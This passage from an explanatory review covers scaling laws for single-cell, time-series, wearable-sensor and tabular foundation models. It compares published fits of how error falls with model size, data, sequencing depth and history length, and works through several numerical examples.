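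| Stage of mouse development | 2,500 | 2,570 | 2,820 |
| Gene activity of a cell with the same ancestor | 2,580 | 4,210 | 5,070 |
| Gene activity of a neighbouring cell | 367 | 2,210 | 5,000 |
| Proteins on the cell surface | 8,100 | 8,090 | 44,960 |

Measurements are nearly deep enough to predict developmental stage, but scVI would need about 14 times as many transcripts to predict a neighbouring cell well. Gowri and colleagues write that Geneformer already has enough transcripts on every dataset, but their figures do not clearly support this for any of the four tasks, and support it only narrowly for surface proteins.

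Geneformer's low requirement is for reaching 90% of its own ceiling, which was 0.4 to 1.4 bits lower than scVI's, so it doesn't make Geneformer the better model. The Geneformer versions in this test had at most 13.5 million parameters and read at most 512 genes per cell. Ignoring all but the most distinctive genes could explain both Geneformer's stability under noise and its low ceiling.

### More cells or deeper measurement

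Gowri and colleagues also varied the number of cells, N, and found a power law with a ceiling:

I(N) = I_∞ − (N/N_sat)^(−s)

N_sat is the number of cells at which the model is one bit short of its ceiling, I_∞. For most models and tasks, N_sat was below 10,000, far fewer cells than the datasets contain. For principal component analysis (PCA), a simple linear method, it was only tens of cells.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 cells with 1,000 transcripts each and can afford to double its total to 200 million transcripts. Let I_max = I_∞ = 3 bits, ū = 2,000 transcripts, N_sat = 10,000 cells and s = 0.5. These values are invented. So is the assumption that the two losses add, because Gowri and colleagues did not fit a joint law. The laboratory currently captures about 1.91 bits. The table shows four ways to allocate the 200 million transcripts, with rounded figures.

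| Cells | Transcripts per cell | Bits lost to noise | Bits lost to too few cells | Bits captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.01 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.19 |
| 50,000 | 4,000 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 2.27 |
| 25,000 | 8,000 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 2.21 |

Doubling the depth gains about three times as much as doubling the number of cells. The best plan uses half the original number of cells and four times the depth. If ū were 200, the original depth would already be enough and the money would be better spent on more cells. The example also leaves out a limit that real laboratories face, since deeper sequencing can only count transcripts that the chemistry has captured.

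### Where extra cells stop helping

DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues ran the largest test of dataset size. According to *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog, 2026), they pretrained 400 models of five designs on up to 22.2 million cells and ran 6,400 experiments. They found no clear scaling law for data, and performance levelled off at a fraction of the size of current training collections. They defined the saturation point as the dataset size at which a model reaches 95% of its best score on tasks such as labelling cell types. Even their full dataset is about a fifth of the 104 million cells used for the newest Geneformer.

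The type of extra data matters too. *scTab*, a study of cell-type classification, built smaller training sets by removing either random cells or whole donors. Performance depended strongly on the number of donors and much less on the number of cells. A thousand more blood cells from the same person add little information to the first thousand, just as extra members of a protein family add little to a sequence database.

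### Training loss keeps falling

In *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Kendiukhov (2026) hid 15% of each cell's gene values and trained models to fill them in. The average squared error fell from 2.10 with 533 parameters to 1.52 with 133,000 and 1.46 with 19 million, then rose slightly to 1.48 with 100 million. The fit gave an exponent of 0.27 for model size and an error floor of 1.44, only 0.02 below the 19-million-parameter model's error.

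Much of that floor probably comes from missed transcripts rather than biology. The training recipe may also have contributed to the flattening. Kendiukhov used one learning rate for every size and only 200,000 cells. In a separate test, the amount of data made almost no difference, but every run had the same number of training steps. Training therefore made about 85 passes over the smallest dataset and about 11 over the largest.

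Sharipov and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment. They compressed each cell into eight codes and trained next-code models with 1.3 million to 84 million parameters on 38 million to 362 million cells, varying the two separately. They tuned the learning rate for each model size and fitted Hoffmann's formula to 22 runs:

L(N, D) = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of cells. The formula predicted to within 0.5% the loss of four runs left out of the fit. It implies that ten times the compute should go to a model 2.6 times as large, trained on 3.9 times as many cells. This would remove more than half of the loss above the floor, a much faster improvement than on text. But the largest run, with 20 million parameters and about 1 billion cells, was already within 0.05 nats of the floor.

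Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* that loss also fell as a power law across five Geneformer models with 38 million to 316 million parameters. All five were trained on the same tenth of the 104 million cells, so the curves can't be used to work out how best to split compute between model size and data.

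### Gains on practical tasks

Chen and colleagues then tested fully trained versions of Geneformer on four questions about genes, including which genes a particular regulator controls. They compared these versions with logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines, three standard methods that learn from labelled examples. The 316-million-parameter version beat all three without any labelled examples. The 104-million-parameter version needed a few labelled examples to do so, and the original 10-million-parameter version needed full fine-tuning. Each comparison used three runs per method.

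The original version is hard to compare with the two newer ones because it trained on 30 million cells that were less varied, and it read half as many genes per cell. The two newer versions are easier to compare. The smaller one made three passes over the data and the larger one made a single pass, so they used almost the same compute. The larger model's advantage suggests that tripling the model's size helped more than making two extra passes.

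In *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) built C2S-Scale by writing each cell as a list of gene names in order of activity and continuing to train ordinary text models on these lists. Larger models, from 410 million to 27 billion parameters, were better at naming cell types and tissues, generating cells and summarising datasets. They call this a scaling law but fitted no formula. The training material held just over 1 billion tokens, about 0.04 per parameter for the largest model, so much of that model's ability must have come from its earlier training on text. Some scores also measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference answer, so a model could score higher by writing better, without knowing more biology.

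*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* reports that Geneformer and another transformer, scGPT, sometimes did worse than simpler methods when used without further training. In Gowri's tests, PCA had a higher ceiling than Geneformer for predicting related and neighbouring cells. Neither comparison included the 316-million-parameter model.

### Why both groups can be right

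Sharipov and colleagues attribute the plateaus to models that are too small. If a study adds cells but keeps the model small, the size penalty in their formula eventually exceeds the data penalty, and more data stop helping. This explanation is doubtful for the 22.2-million-cell study. At that many cells, their formula gives a data penalty of about 0.28 nats, which the size penalty exceeds only for models with fewer than about 1 million parameters. If the formula carries over to the other designs, most larger models should still have benefited from more cells.

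A better explanation is that lower loss need not improve performance on the tasks in the plateau studies. Sharipov and colleagues tested a model with 4.4 million parameters on generating cells of a given type. During training, the correlation between the average gene activity of generated and real cells rose from 0.947 to 0.960. The correlation between two groups of real cells, after the same compression, was 0.964. The small model had nearly reached the maximum, so a larger one could score only slightly higher.

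Cell-type labelling has the same problem. *Saturation in Single-Cell Foundation Model Benchmarks Signals Identifiability Failure, Not Solved Capability* notes that leading models score above 85–95% on standard tests, and argues that scores this close to the maximum are weak evidence of which model is better. A plateau on such a test can't show that scaling has stopped working, but it does show that users who only want cell-type labels have little reason to use a larger model.

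### Predicting the effect of switching a gene off

Drug developers want to know how a cell's gene activity changes when one gene stops working. Laboratories can switch genes off one at a time and sequence the cells, but they can't test every gene in every cell type.

A useful model has to beat two simple predictions of how a cell responds to losing a gene. One is that nothing changes, and the other is that the cell responds as cells did, on average, to the loss of other genes. If a deletion changes the activity of 50 genes out of 5,000, predicting no change is right for 99% of genes and correlates almost perfectly with the true result. A fair test therefore scores the predicted change from untreated cells, preferably on the genes that respond.

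X-Cell, a family of models with 83 million to 3.1 billion parameters, is the most direct test of scale on this kind of task. Its training loss followed a power law in model size, but Sharipov and colleagues report that its correlation on the responding genes stopped improving at about 1.6 billion parameters. X-Cell's developers attributed this to the limited variety of the data, which covered about 10,700 combinations of a perturbation (a deliberate change to the cell) and a cellular setting. Dibaeinia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model of fixed size. For the same number of cells, the model predicted a perturbation's effects better if it had seen that perturbation in more settings. The number of cells itself mattered little.

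The studies that report gains from larger models provide weaker evidence on gene deletion:

- Rizvi and colleagues tested C2S-Scale on immune signals and drugs. On the immune signals it beat scGen, CellOT and scGPT, three specialised models, but the comparison included neither of the simple predictions.
- Chen and colleagues simulated deleting GATA4, a heart-disease gene, in heart muscle cells. The 316-million-parameter Geneformer shifted GATA4's known direct targets more than other genes. This compares groups of genes, not methods, so a simple ranking by how closely each gene's activity follows GATA4's might do as well.
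- Gandhi, Javadi and colleagues (2025), in *Tahoe-x1*, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on cells treated with drugs. Sharipov and colleagues point out that the amount of data changed along with model size, and that a separate model made the perturbation predictions.
- Bai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *scLong*, report that their billion-parameter model beat both general and specialised models at predicting responses to genetic changes. It also received a database of known gene functions, so size may not be the cause.

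General pretraining can even worsen a model's fit to the cells used in these experiments. Sharipov and colleagues tracked the loss on untreated cells from a perturbation benchmark. It fell sharply at first, then rose for the rest of training and ended above its starting point, while loss on the main dataset kept falling. This happened at every model size and data budget. They suggest that the model increasingly fitted the broad mix of tissues in the main dataset at the expense of the benchmark's few cell lines.

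Noise affects the test data as well as the training data. The test sets for *CytoWave* (2026), a model pretrained on perturbation experiments, range from fewer than ten cells per perturbation to more than 1,000. If cells vary equally in both cases, an average over 5 cells has about 14 times the random error of an average over 1,000. On the smallest sets, even a perfect model would score poorly, and a real gain from scale could be too small to detect.

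## Time series: model size, length of history and forecast error

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as a city's hourly electricity use or a shop's daily sales. Forecasters traditionally fit a separate model to each series. A time series foundation model instead learns from a large collection of series from unrelated fields, then forecasts a new series without further training. As with DNA models, developers must choose both the model's size and how much of the sequence it reads. Forecast error falls only slowly as these models grow. Giving a model a longer history, up to about 4,000 time steps, usually reduces error more than making the model larger.

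### Turning numbers into tokens

Measurements can take any value, so they have no fixed vocabulary as text does. The simplest way to turn a series into tokens is to make each measurement a token, so a history of 2,048 hourly readings (about 85 days) takes 2,048 tokens. Many recent models instead cut the series into patches, often of 32 neighbouring steps, and a small network turns each patch into one token. With patches of 32 steps, the same history takes 64 tokens. The original Chronos models from Amazon round each value to one of a fixed set of bins, which gives them a vocabulary like that of text.

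Series also differ in scale, so developers usually subtract the average and divide by the typical variation before giving the numbers to the model, then reverse this for the forecast. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models from the software-monitoring company Datadog that then applies the function ln(z + √(z² + 1)) to each scaled value z. This leaves 0.1 almost unchanged but turns 1,000 into 7.6, so a sudden spike in web traffic doesn't swamp the ordinary readings.

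### Scoring a forecast

The usual baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle. For hourly electricity use, its forecast for 3 p.m. tomorrow is the demand at 3 p.m. today. If a model misses by 7 megawatts on average and the seasonal naive forecast misses by 10, the model's relative error is 0.7. A value of 1 means the model did no better than repeating the last cycle.

Many papers report the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the model's average absolute error by that of a naive forecast. Some use the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, and others repeat the latest value, so MASE values from different papers may not be comparable. The standard score for models that predict a range of outcomes is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which evaluates the whole range and equals the absolute error when the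 forecast is a single number.

Training loss is closer to a measure of practical usefulness for time series models than for protein or cell models, because time series models are trained on forecasting itself. They can still fail on unfamiliar series or when forecasting much further ahead than they did in training.

### Early scaling laws

In *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*, Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters on 8 billion measurements from 38 sources, including weather, traffic, building energy use and audio. Each measurement was one token, and the models read 256 steps of history. Error in predicting the next step followed a power law in model size, compute and data. The table gives the exponents, all fitted without an error floor.

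| Scaled quantity | Squared error | CRPS | Log-likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.042 | 0.036 | 0.151 |
| Training compute | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.101 |
| Training data | 0.062 | 0.027 | 0.188 |

Ten times the parameters therefore cuts the squared error by about 9%, and ten times the data cuts it by 13%. The last column is less reliable because the team added 2 to every loss value, which changes the slope. They did this because the loss can be negative for continuous values, and a power law can't describe negative values.

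The exponents don't settle how to divide resources between model size and data, because the answer depends on the error measure. For the errors due to limited model size and limited data to shrink at the same rate, data should grow as model size raised to the ratio of the model-size exponent to the data exponent. A model ten times larger would then need about 5 times the data by squared error, 6 times by log-likelihood and 22 times by CRPS. The compute exponents also come from the lowest loss that any model had reached at each compute budget, including models partway through their learning-rate schedules. The same practice distorted Kaplan's fits on text.

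Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Scaling Laws for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar data. They trained models on 16.8 billion measurements from 39 datasets, in patches of 32 steps, and evaluated them on held-out data from the same sources and on datasets outside the training collection. Error fell roughly as a power law on both. Doubling the training data cut the average percentage error by about 10% on the unfamiliar datasets but only 3% on the familiar ones, which implies exponents of about 0.15 and 0.04.

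Exponential smoothing, a classical method that gives recent observations the most weight, beat the pretrained models on unfamiliar data until they had about 3 million parameters. Yao and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's size calls for about 1.7 times the data. They based this on separate fits for size and data, without isoFLOP curves.

Their comparison of designs shows how much a scaling exponent depends on the loss. When they retrained Chronos, its log-likelihood loss barely improved with size. Chronos sorts values into bins, and this loss penalises a forecast in the neighbouring bin as much as one far from the true value. On a measure that takes distance into account, Chronos scaled slightly better than an ordinary transformer on familiar data but did worse on unfamiliar data.

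Both teams left out very noisy series, so their models' minimum error was probably lower than it would be on typical business or hospital data. Results differed for simulated chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow exponentially. *Scaling Law for Large-Scale Pre-Training Using Chaotic Time Series* (2025) found that the number of training samples needed for a given accuracy rose exponentially with how far ahead the model forecast, and found no scaling law for model size.

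### Why a longer history can hurt

More history should never make a perfect forecaster worse, since it could ignore the older readings. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting*, explain why real models can get worse by splitting the error into two parts:

- **Bayesian loss** is what a perfect forecaster would still get wrong with that much history. It falls as the history grows.
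- **Approximation loss** is the gap between the trained model and that perfect forecaster. It rises with longer histories, because the model must learn from inputs with more dimensions.

Shi and colleagues show that when training data are scarce, the approximation loss is proportional to d × D^(−2/d), where D is the number of training samples and d is the intrinsic dimension of the history. As in Bahri's geometric account, extra data lower this loss much more slowly when d is large. Training samples also overlap, because forecasters usually slide a window along the series one step at a time. This makes the effective number of independent samples closer to D divided by the length of the history. A longer history therefore makes the problem harder and also reduces the effective number of samples.

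The best length of history minimizes the sum of the two parts of the forecast error. In experiments on standard forecasting datasets, Shi and colleagues found that this length grew with the amount of training data and also depended on how quickly old readings stop being useful. For exchange rates, a linear model did best with fewer than 30 steps. For ETTh1, an electricity-transformer dataset, the best length was over 300 steps, even with only 11% of the training data.

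*Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that, on the same ETTh1 data, lengthening the history from 720 to 3,000 steps raised the squared error of PatchTST, a transformer that reads patches, by 68% and that of a plain transformer by about 200%. The paper calls this an inverse scaling law, but I think Shi's explanation is enough. ETTh1 holds two years of hourly readings, about 17,400 steps, so fewer than six windows of 3,000 steps fit into it without overlapping. A foundation model has trained on far more series, so it should tolerate a much longer history.

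### Toto 2.0: one recipe at five sizes

Until 2026, larger versions of the same foundation model often forecast worse than smaller ones, and how they were trained is a likely cause. Edwards and colleagues found that a badly chosen learning rate could make a large model perform worse than a small one, and the best rate changes with the network's width. Khwaja and colleagues tuned their settings on a model with 10 million parameters, using a method that keeps the best learning rate the same at every width. They then trained Toto 2.0 in five sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters.

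On BOOM, a benchmark of software-monitoring data, the average rank by CRPS (lower is better) improved with each increase in model size, from 7.17 for the smallest model to 5.53, 4.26, 3.96 and 3.88 for the largest. Results also improved with each increase in size on GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, although the models were trained only on Datadog's own measurements and synthetic series. On a third benchmark, TIME, the 313-million-parameter model ranked slightly ahead of the 1-billion-parameter model.

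The gains from larger models shrink quickly. The last eightfold increase in size improved the BOOM rank by only 0.38 places, and a rank doesn't show how much the error fell. Khwaja and colleagues fitted no scaling law, and their runs can't show the best balance between model size and training data. The three larger models were each trained on 5.04 trillion measurements and the two smaller ones on 3.4 trillion. The ratio of patches to parameters was therefore about 26,000 for the smallest model and 64 for the largest.

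### One law for 21 models

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, measured the effect of size on forecast error by testing 21 released models, including all five sizes of Toto 2.0. They used 23 tasks from GIFT-Eval in six fields, histories of 128 to 8,192 steps and forecasts up to 720 steps ahead. This gave 18,768 results, which they averaged over tasks into 1,070 points. Their fitted law has five constants:

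ln R = 0.965780 + 0.042866 ln H − 0.362138 ln W − 0.001846 ln N ln W + 0.022217 (ln W)²

R is the error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, H is the number of steps forecast, W is the number of steps of history and N is the model's size in millions of parameters. For a forecast of 96 steps from a history of 2,048, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The constant and the forecast length contribute 0.966 + 0.196 = 1.161.
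2. The two terms that contain only the history contribute −2.761 + 1.292 = −1.470.
3. The size term contributes −0.020 for 4 million parameters and −0.110 for 2.5 billion.
4. The totals are −0.328 and −0.418, so R is 0.721 for the small model and 0.658 for the large one.

A model 625 times larger therefore has 8.7% less error. The table repeats the calculation for other histories.

| Steps of history | R, 4 million parameters | R, 2.5 billion parameters | Cut from 625× the size |
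|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.918 | 0.867 | 5.6% |
| 512 | 0.780 | 0.724 | 7.1% |
| 2,048 | 0.721 | 0.658 | 8.7% |
| 4,096 | 0.715 | 0.648 | 9.4% |
| 8,192 | 0.726 | 0.652 | 10.2% |

Lengthening the history reduces error more than enlarging the model, though model size helps more when the history is longer. On this fit, the 4-million-parameter model with 2,048 steps of history is about as accurate as the 2.5-billion-parameter model with 512. The relative error rises by only about 3% for each doubling of the forecast horizon H, partly because the seasonal naive forecast gets worse too.

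At 2,048 steps, the exponent for model size is only 0.014, below the 0.036 that Edwards and colleagues found for CRPS. However, the two studies measured different things, because Edwards and colleagues scored only the next step, on data like the training data. Dai's estimate is also uncertain. When Dai's team repeated the fit on resampled datasets, the 95% range for the size constant was 0.00090 to 0.00322, so the 8.7% cut could be between about 4% and 15%.

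The law describes trained models and has no term for training data or compute, so a developer can't use it to decide how to divide a training budget.

### Predicting Toto 2.0 from other models

Dai and colleagues then removed all five Toto models, refitted the law on the other 16 and used it to predict Toto's errors. Averaged over the five forecast lengths, the predictions were close, off by 1.09% with a history of 2,048 steps and 1.50% with 4,096. The refit estimated the effect of size from families whose members ranged from 14 million to 311 million parameters, and that effect held for Toto models from 4 million to 2.5 billion.

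The test is easier than it sounds, however, because Toto's errors vary little with size. If the law is right, a flat line through the middle of the curve would miss by only about 3% on average. The law's predictions for the 150 individual points, each for one model, history and forecast length, were off by 11.53%. Averaging over forecast lengths let errors in opposite directions cancel. The table compares the average prediction error of the full law with that of two simpler ones.

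| Formula | All 1,070 points | 111 published GIFT-Eval points | 150 held-out Toto points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error everywhere | 14.83% | 16.92% | 17.10% |
| Law without model size | 9.96% | 13.01% | 11.84% |
| Full law | 10.13% | 12.82% | 11.53% |

Leaving model size out of the law hardly changes its accuracy, and the differences are within the statistical uncertainty. The size effect is probably real, since it appears within families of models and its estimated range excludes zero. But it is smaller than the law's typical error on a single point, so testing two models is a better way to choose between them for one forecasting job than relying on the law.

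### Why history saturates

In the fitted law, extra history stops reducing forecast error at about 3,700 steps for a 4-million-parameter model and 4,800 for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. The raw results are similar: across eight models and 12 tasks with complete data at every length, going from 1,024 to 2,048 steps cut the error by 3.5%, and going on to 4,096 cut it by another 1.3%. Beyond that, the error rose slightly.

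Dai and colleagues explain this by separating the current state of a series from the rule that governs it. Suppose that each value equals the previous one times a constant φ, plus random noise. The last value is all a forecaster needs to know about the present, but estimating φ takes many past values. In their simplified theory, the variance of the forecast error is

V(W) = σ² + Σ aⱼ / (1 + bⱼW) + U

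σ² is noise that nobody can predict. Each term in the sum is the remaining uncertainty about one part of the rule, which shrinks as the history W grows. U is the variance from parts of the rule that the model can't use at all. Once the middle terms are small, more history has almost nothing left to reduce. A larger model can move part of the rule from U into the sum, and the benefit grows with W because a longer history pins that part down more precisely. This is why size and history reinforce each other in the fitted law.

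Today's models also use history inefficiently. Dai and colleagues simulated pairs of series that followed opposite rules but had identical last 96 values, so only the older values showed which rule applied. A calculation given the two possible rules could tell them apart almost perfectly from 512 steps. The foundation models TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos 2 were still improving at 2,048 steps, but made substantial errors even then.

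The limit of about 4,000 steps may therefore reflect how developers have trained their models as much as the data. Toto 2.0, for example, was trained on windows of 4,096 steps. The upturn beyond 4,000 steps is also uncertain, because only nine of the 21 models accept 8,192 steps. A formula that levels off without turning up predicted held-out datasets almost as well as one that turns up (11.90% error against 11.77%). The limit covers very different lengths of time, from about two weeks for readings every five minutes to over five months for hourly readings.

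### Do simple models do as well?

Critics argue that much of this pretraining is unnecessary. Dai and colleagues describe several studies in which models trained on the series being forecast were competitive with foundation models, even though some of these models were very simple. In one study, a method that finds a similar stretch of the past and copies what followed it rivalled foundation models on simulated physical systems. *Does Scaling Law Apply in Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) reports results for 11 models, and the best one depends on the dataset and how far ahead the models forecast.

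Dai and colleagues replied by giving foundation models the same records as models trained for a single task. They trained DLinear, a linear model, and PatchTST separately on each of the 23 tasks. As the training record grew from 1,024 to 8,192 steps, the relative error on 96-step forecasts fell from 1.042 to 0.931 for DLinear and from 0.885 to 0.833 for PatchTST. The average foundation model did better at every length, though its lead over PatchTST narrowed. The trained models were at a disadvantage because they could read only the latest 96 steps when making a forecast.

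A second experiment varied that limit. The table gives the relative error for 96-step forecasts, averaged over training records of 4,096 and 8,192 steps.

| Model | Reads 96 steps | Reads 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear, trained on the task | 1.041 | 0.886 |
| PatchTST, trained on the task | 0.914 | 0.858 |
| TimesFM 2.5, no further training | 1.043 | 0.804 |
| TimesFM 2.5, fine-tuned on the task | 0.826 | 0.749 |

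With 96 input steps, the foundation model was worse than PatchTST and no better than the linear model. With 512, it beat both. The trained models had stored what they learned from the long record in their parameters, while the foundation model could use only the steps in its input. Many of the disagreements in this field may result from how much history each side gave the other's models. Shi and colleagues had already recommended comparing models with each given the history length that suits it best.

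Fine-tuning beat both approaches. At 512 steps it cut TimesFM's error by about 7%, close to the reduction the fitted law predicts from making a model 625 times larger. A user with a long record should therefore fine-tune a modest model before trying a much larger one. The foundation model is most useful when there is no time or data for training, but Dai's tasks all had more than 1,000 past observations, so they don't show how well it does on short records.

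Classical methods also keep an advantage on simple, regular signals. Khwaja and colleagues used Toto 2.0 models of different sizes to extend a mixture of three repeating waves by 8,192 steps. The smallest model's forecasts collapsed and the largest model's kept most of the pattern, but the researchers note that a properly fitted seasonal model would have continued it cleanly.

### Wearable sensors

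Researchers mostly use time series from watches and fitness bands to infer a person's health, not to forecast the next reading. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) introduced Google's large sensor model, LSM, trained on up to 40 million hours of minute-by-minute heart rate, movement and other signals from over 165,000 people, and reported scaling laws for filling in and extending the signals. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 2 billion hours from 5 million people. With all the data, a 100-million-parameter model had a 31% lower loss than one with 100,000 parameters, which implies an exponent of about 0.05 for model size. The larger model's average AUROC on health classification tasks was 0.09 higher, a much clearer practical gain than larger health-record models showed for new diagnoses.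 Still, it beat predictions from demographic facts such as age and sex on only 24 of 30 tasks. *SensorLM* (2025), which pairs sensor data with text, found diminishing returns beyond 12 million hours for some model sizes. Nearly all of this evidence comes from similar devices worn in the same place, and a survey, *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026), describes it as an open question whether the laws hold across the mixture of devices people actually wear.

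## Tables: synthetic training data and the number of rows supplied

Many business and hospital records are tables, with one row per customer or patient and one column per attribute. Analysts usually train a new model for each table, and their standard choice has been gradient-boosted trees, one of the baselines for the health-record models. A tabular foundation model instead learns from a huge number of other tables, then makes predictions for a new table without further training.

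For tables, "more data" can mean more tables in pretraining or more labelled rows that the user supplies from the table at hand. Error follows power laws in the amount of pretraining data, much as it does for text. Supplying more rows generally helps too, but the gain depends on the table and the model, and outdated rows can make predictions worse.

### Prediction without training

Suppose a lender has records of 5,000 past loans, with each borrower's income, debts and whether they repaid. To assess a new applicant, the model reads all 5,000 rows along with the applicant's row, where the outcome is blank, and returns a probability of repayment. Its parameters don't change. This is called in-context prediction. The model uses the past loans and the applicant's own row but not other applicants' rows, so the result doesn't depend on who else applied that day.

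Pretraining repeats this exercise on one table after another, hiding some of the answers and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. It needs far more tables than the public ones available, so most developers generate their own. *LimiX-2* (2026) introduces a model from Stable AI and Tsinghua University, and its recipe is typical:

1. Choose a random number of rows and columns, and decide whether the task is to predict a category or a number.
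2. Draw a random network of arrows between variables, showing which ones affect which.
3. Give the starting variables random values. Calculate each of the others from its causes, using a random function (such as a decision tree or a periodic curve) plus noise.
4. Keep only some of the variables as columns, and make one of them the target.
5. Rescale the values, and cut the target into classes if the task needs categories.

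The supply of synthetic tables is unlimited, so models trained on them avoid the data shortage that limits health-record models. However, synthetic tables may differ from real ones in important ways.

### A law for real tables

In *TabDPT*, Ma, Thomas and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model on real tables rather than synthetic ones, using 123 public datasets with 32 million rows and 2 billion table cells. At each training step they picked a random column as the target and shuffled or dropped others, which turned one table into many tasks. When they used only each table's original target, the model began to overfit after about 50 passes over the data.

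They then fitted Hoffmann's formula to models with 33,000 to 78 million parameters, trained on 52 million to 2 billion cells:

L(P, D) = A/P^0.42 + B/D^0.39 + E

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of cells and E is the floor. Using ten times as many parameters would remove 62% of the size penalty, and using ten times as many cells would remove 59% of the data penalty. With Hoffmann's exponents for text, the figures are 54% and 48%. The loss here averages a classification loss with one minus the correlation on numerical targets, so its exponents aren't strictly comparable with those for text.

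The formula also can't show how to split a compute budget, because its D is the number of cells in the collection, which the models read many times. Hoffmann's D is the number of tokens a model processes in training.

In this law, a cell from a new table counts the same as another cell from a familiar table. *PluRel* (2026), which covers synthetic databases made of linked tables, varies the number of databases and the number of training tokens separately, with one training run for each of 56 combinations of 8 to 1,024 databases and 0.5 billion to 32 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in the number of databases when tokens were plentiful, and in the number of tokens when databases were plentiful. The fits left out the largest number of databases and the largest number of tokens, and the results at those sizes fell roughly on the fitted lines. This is a modest test, since each held-out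 size was only twice the largest one used in the fit.

Ma and colleagues found that pretraining on real tables gave a lower test loss than pretraining on synthetic tables from an early generator, but generators have improved since. LimiX-2, pretrained only on synthetic tables, now performs far better than TabDPT, which was pretrained on real ones, on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets.

### Six thousand small runs

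Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether scaling laws fitted to synthetic pretraining hold at larger budgets. They trained a simplified version of TabPFNv2, a widely used tabular model, 6,075 times, varying eight settings that included the network's width and depth, the learning rate, and the maximum number of rows and columns in each synthetic table. The models had between 1,826 and 553,482 parameters.

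The team took the best result from any run at each compute budget up to 10¹⁶ FLOP and fitted the basic power law with a floor to those results. They then trained 45 more models at 10¹⁷ FLOP. All runs used a constant learning rate, so a model saved partway through is equivalent to a shorter run. This avoids the schedule problem that distorted Kaplan's fits.

| Measure | Predicted at 10¹⁷ FLOP | Best observed |
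|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out synthetic tables | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| Log loss on real tables | 0.289 | 0.309 |
| AUROC on real tables | 0.873 | 0.877 |

Log loss is an average penalty like training loss, here applied to predicted categories. The log loss forecast was too optimistic by about 6%, even though the fitted curve had closely matched the smaller runs (R² of 0.986). A less thorough search at the largest budget may explain part of the miss, because the team made only 45 runs there, compared with 4,050 at the smallest. However, those 45 models slightly beat the AUROC forecast.

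The forecasts covered a tenfold increase in compute. The largest LimiX-2 model is more than 700 times as large as the largest model in the 6,075 runs, so the fitted constants provide little evidence about models of that size.

Hog and colleagues also found that the best split of compute between parameters and training data depends on the test. The runs with the lowest loss on synthetic tables used more of any extra compute for parameters, while those with the best scores on real tables used more of it for additional synthetic data. One possible reason, which the team didn't test, is that the synthetic test tables come from the same generator as the training tables, so a larger model can gain by learning features of the generator that real tables lack. They recommend measuring both synthetic loss and real-table scores, and treating the two best splits as the ends of a range.

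### The tables themselves have to grow

Developers of text models scale the model and the number of tokens. Hog and colleagues found that developers of table models must also scale the size of each synthetic table. They compared the best runs limited to small tables (at most 4 columns and 100 rows), limited to larger tables (up to 16 columns and 400 rows), and with no limit. Neither restricted group matched the unrestricted runs across the whole range of compute. The best runs used more rows and more columns as compute increased.

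A larger table takes more compute per cell, because the model compares each cell with more of the others in its row and column. With a small compute budget, training on large tables leaves the model with few examples. With a large budget, the model presumably has little left to learn from small tables. A developer who increased the model size and the number of tables without enlarging the tables would fall behind the best scaling curve and could mistake the shortfall for a limit on performance.

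Fixing the tables at the larger size also produced a curve that no single power law could fit. AUROC on real data stayed flat at first, rose sharply, then improved slowly. The formula with the lowest error on held-out budgets predicted scores up to 0.030 above the curve for all runs combined, which is impossible because that curve already includes the runs with large tables. The team therefore preferred a formula that stayed below the combined curve, although its held-out error was twice as high (0.008 against 0.004).

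### Predicted scores above the maximum

*LimiX* (2025), the report on LimiX-2's predecessor, contains a more obvious impossibility. One of its fits is

AUROC = 1.30 − 0.56 × N^(−0.014)

where N is the quantity being scaled. As N grows, the predicted score approaches 1.30, but AUROC can't exceed 1.

The fitted ceiling is unreliable because the exponent is so small. Over any range that a developer can test, N^(−0.014) is almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of N. The data therefore determine the slope of the curve but hardly constrain where it levels off, so a fit can put the ceiling at 1.30 as easily as at 0.95. This formula passes 1 only when N reaches about 2 × 10¹⁹, so its predictions near the tested range may be sensible even though its estimate of the best achievable score is worthless.

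Hog and colleagues fit 1 − AUROC with a floor that must be positive. This keeps every predicted AUROC below 1, but it doesn't guarantee that the floor is accurate.

### Choosing the winner on too few datasets

A scaling curve built from the best run at each budget also suffers from selection bias, because the best score on a handful of datasets is partly due to luck. Suppose that 1,000 training settings all have a true AUROC of 0.85, and that chance typically moves a setting's score on any one dataset by 0.02. If a team tests them all on one dataset, the best setting will score about 0.915. With eight datasets the best average will be about 0.873, and with 20 about 0.864.

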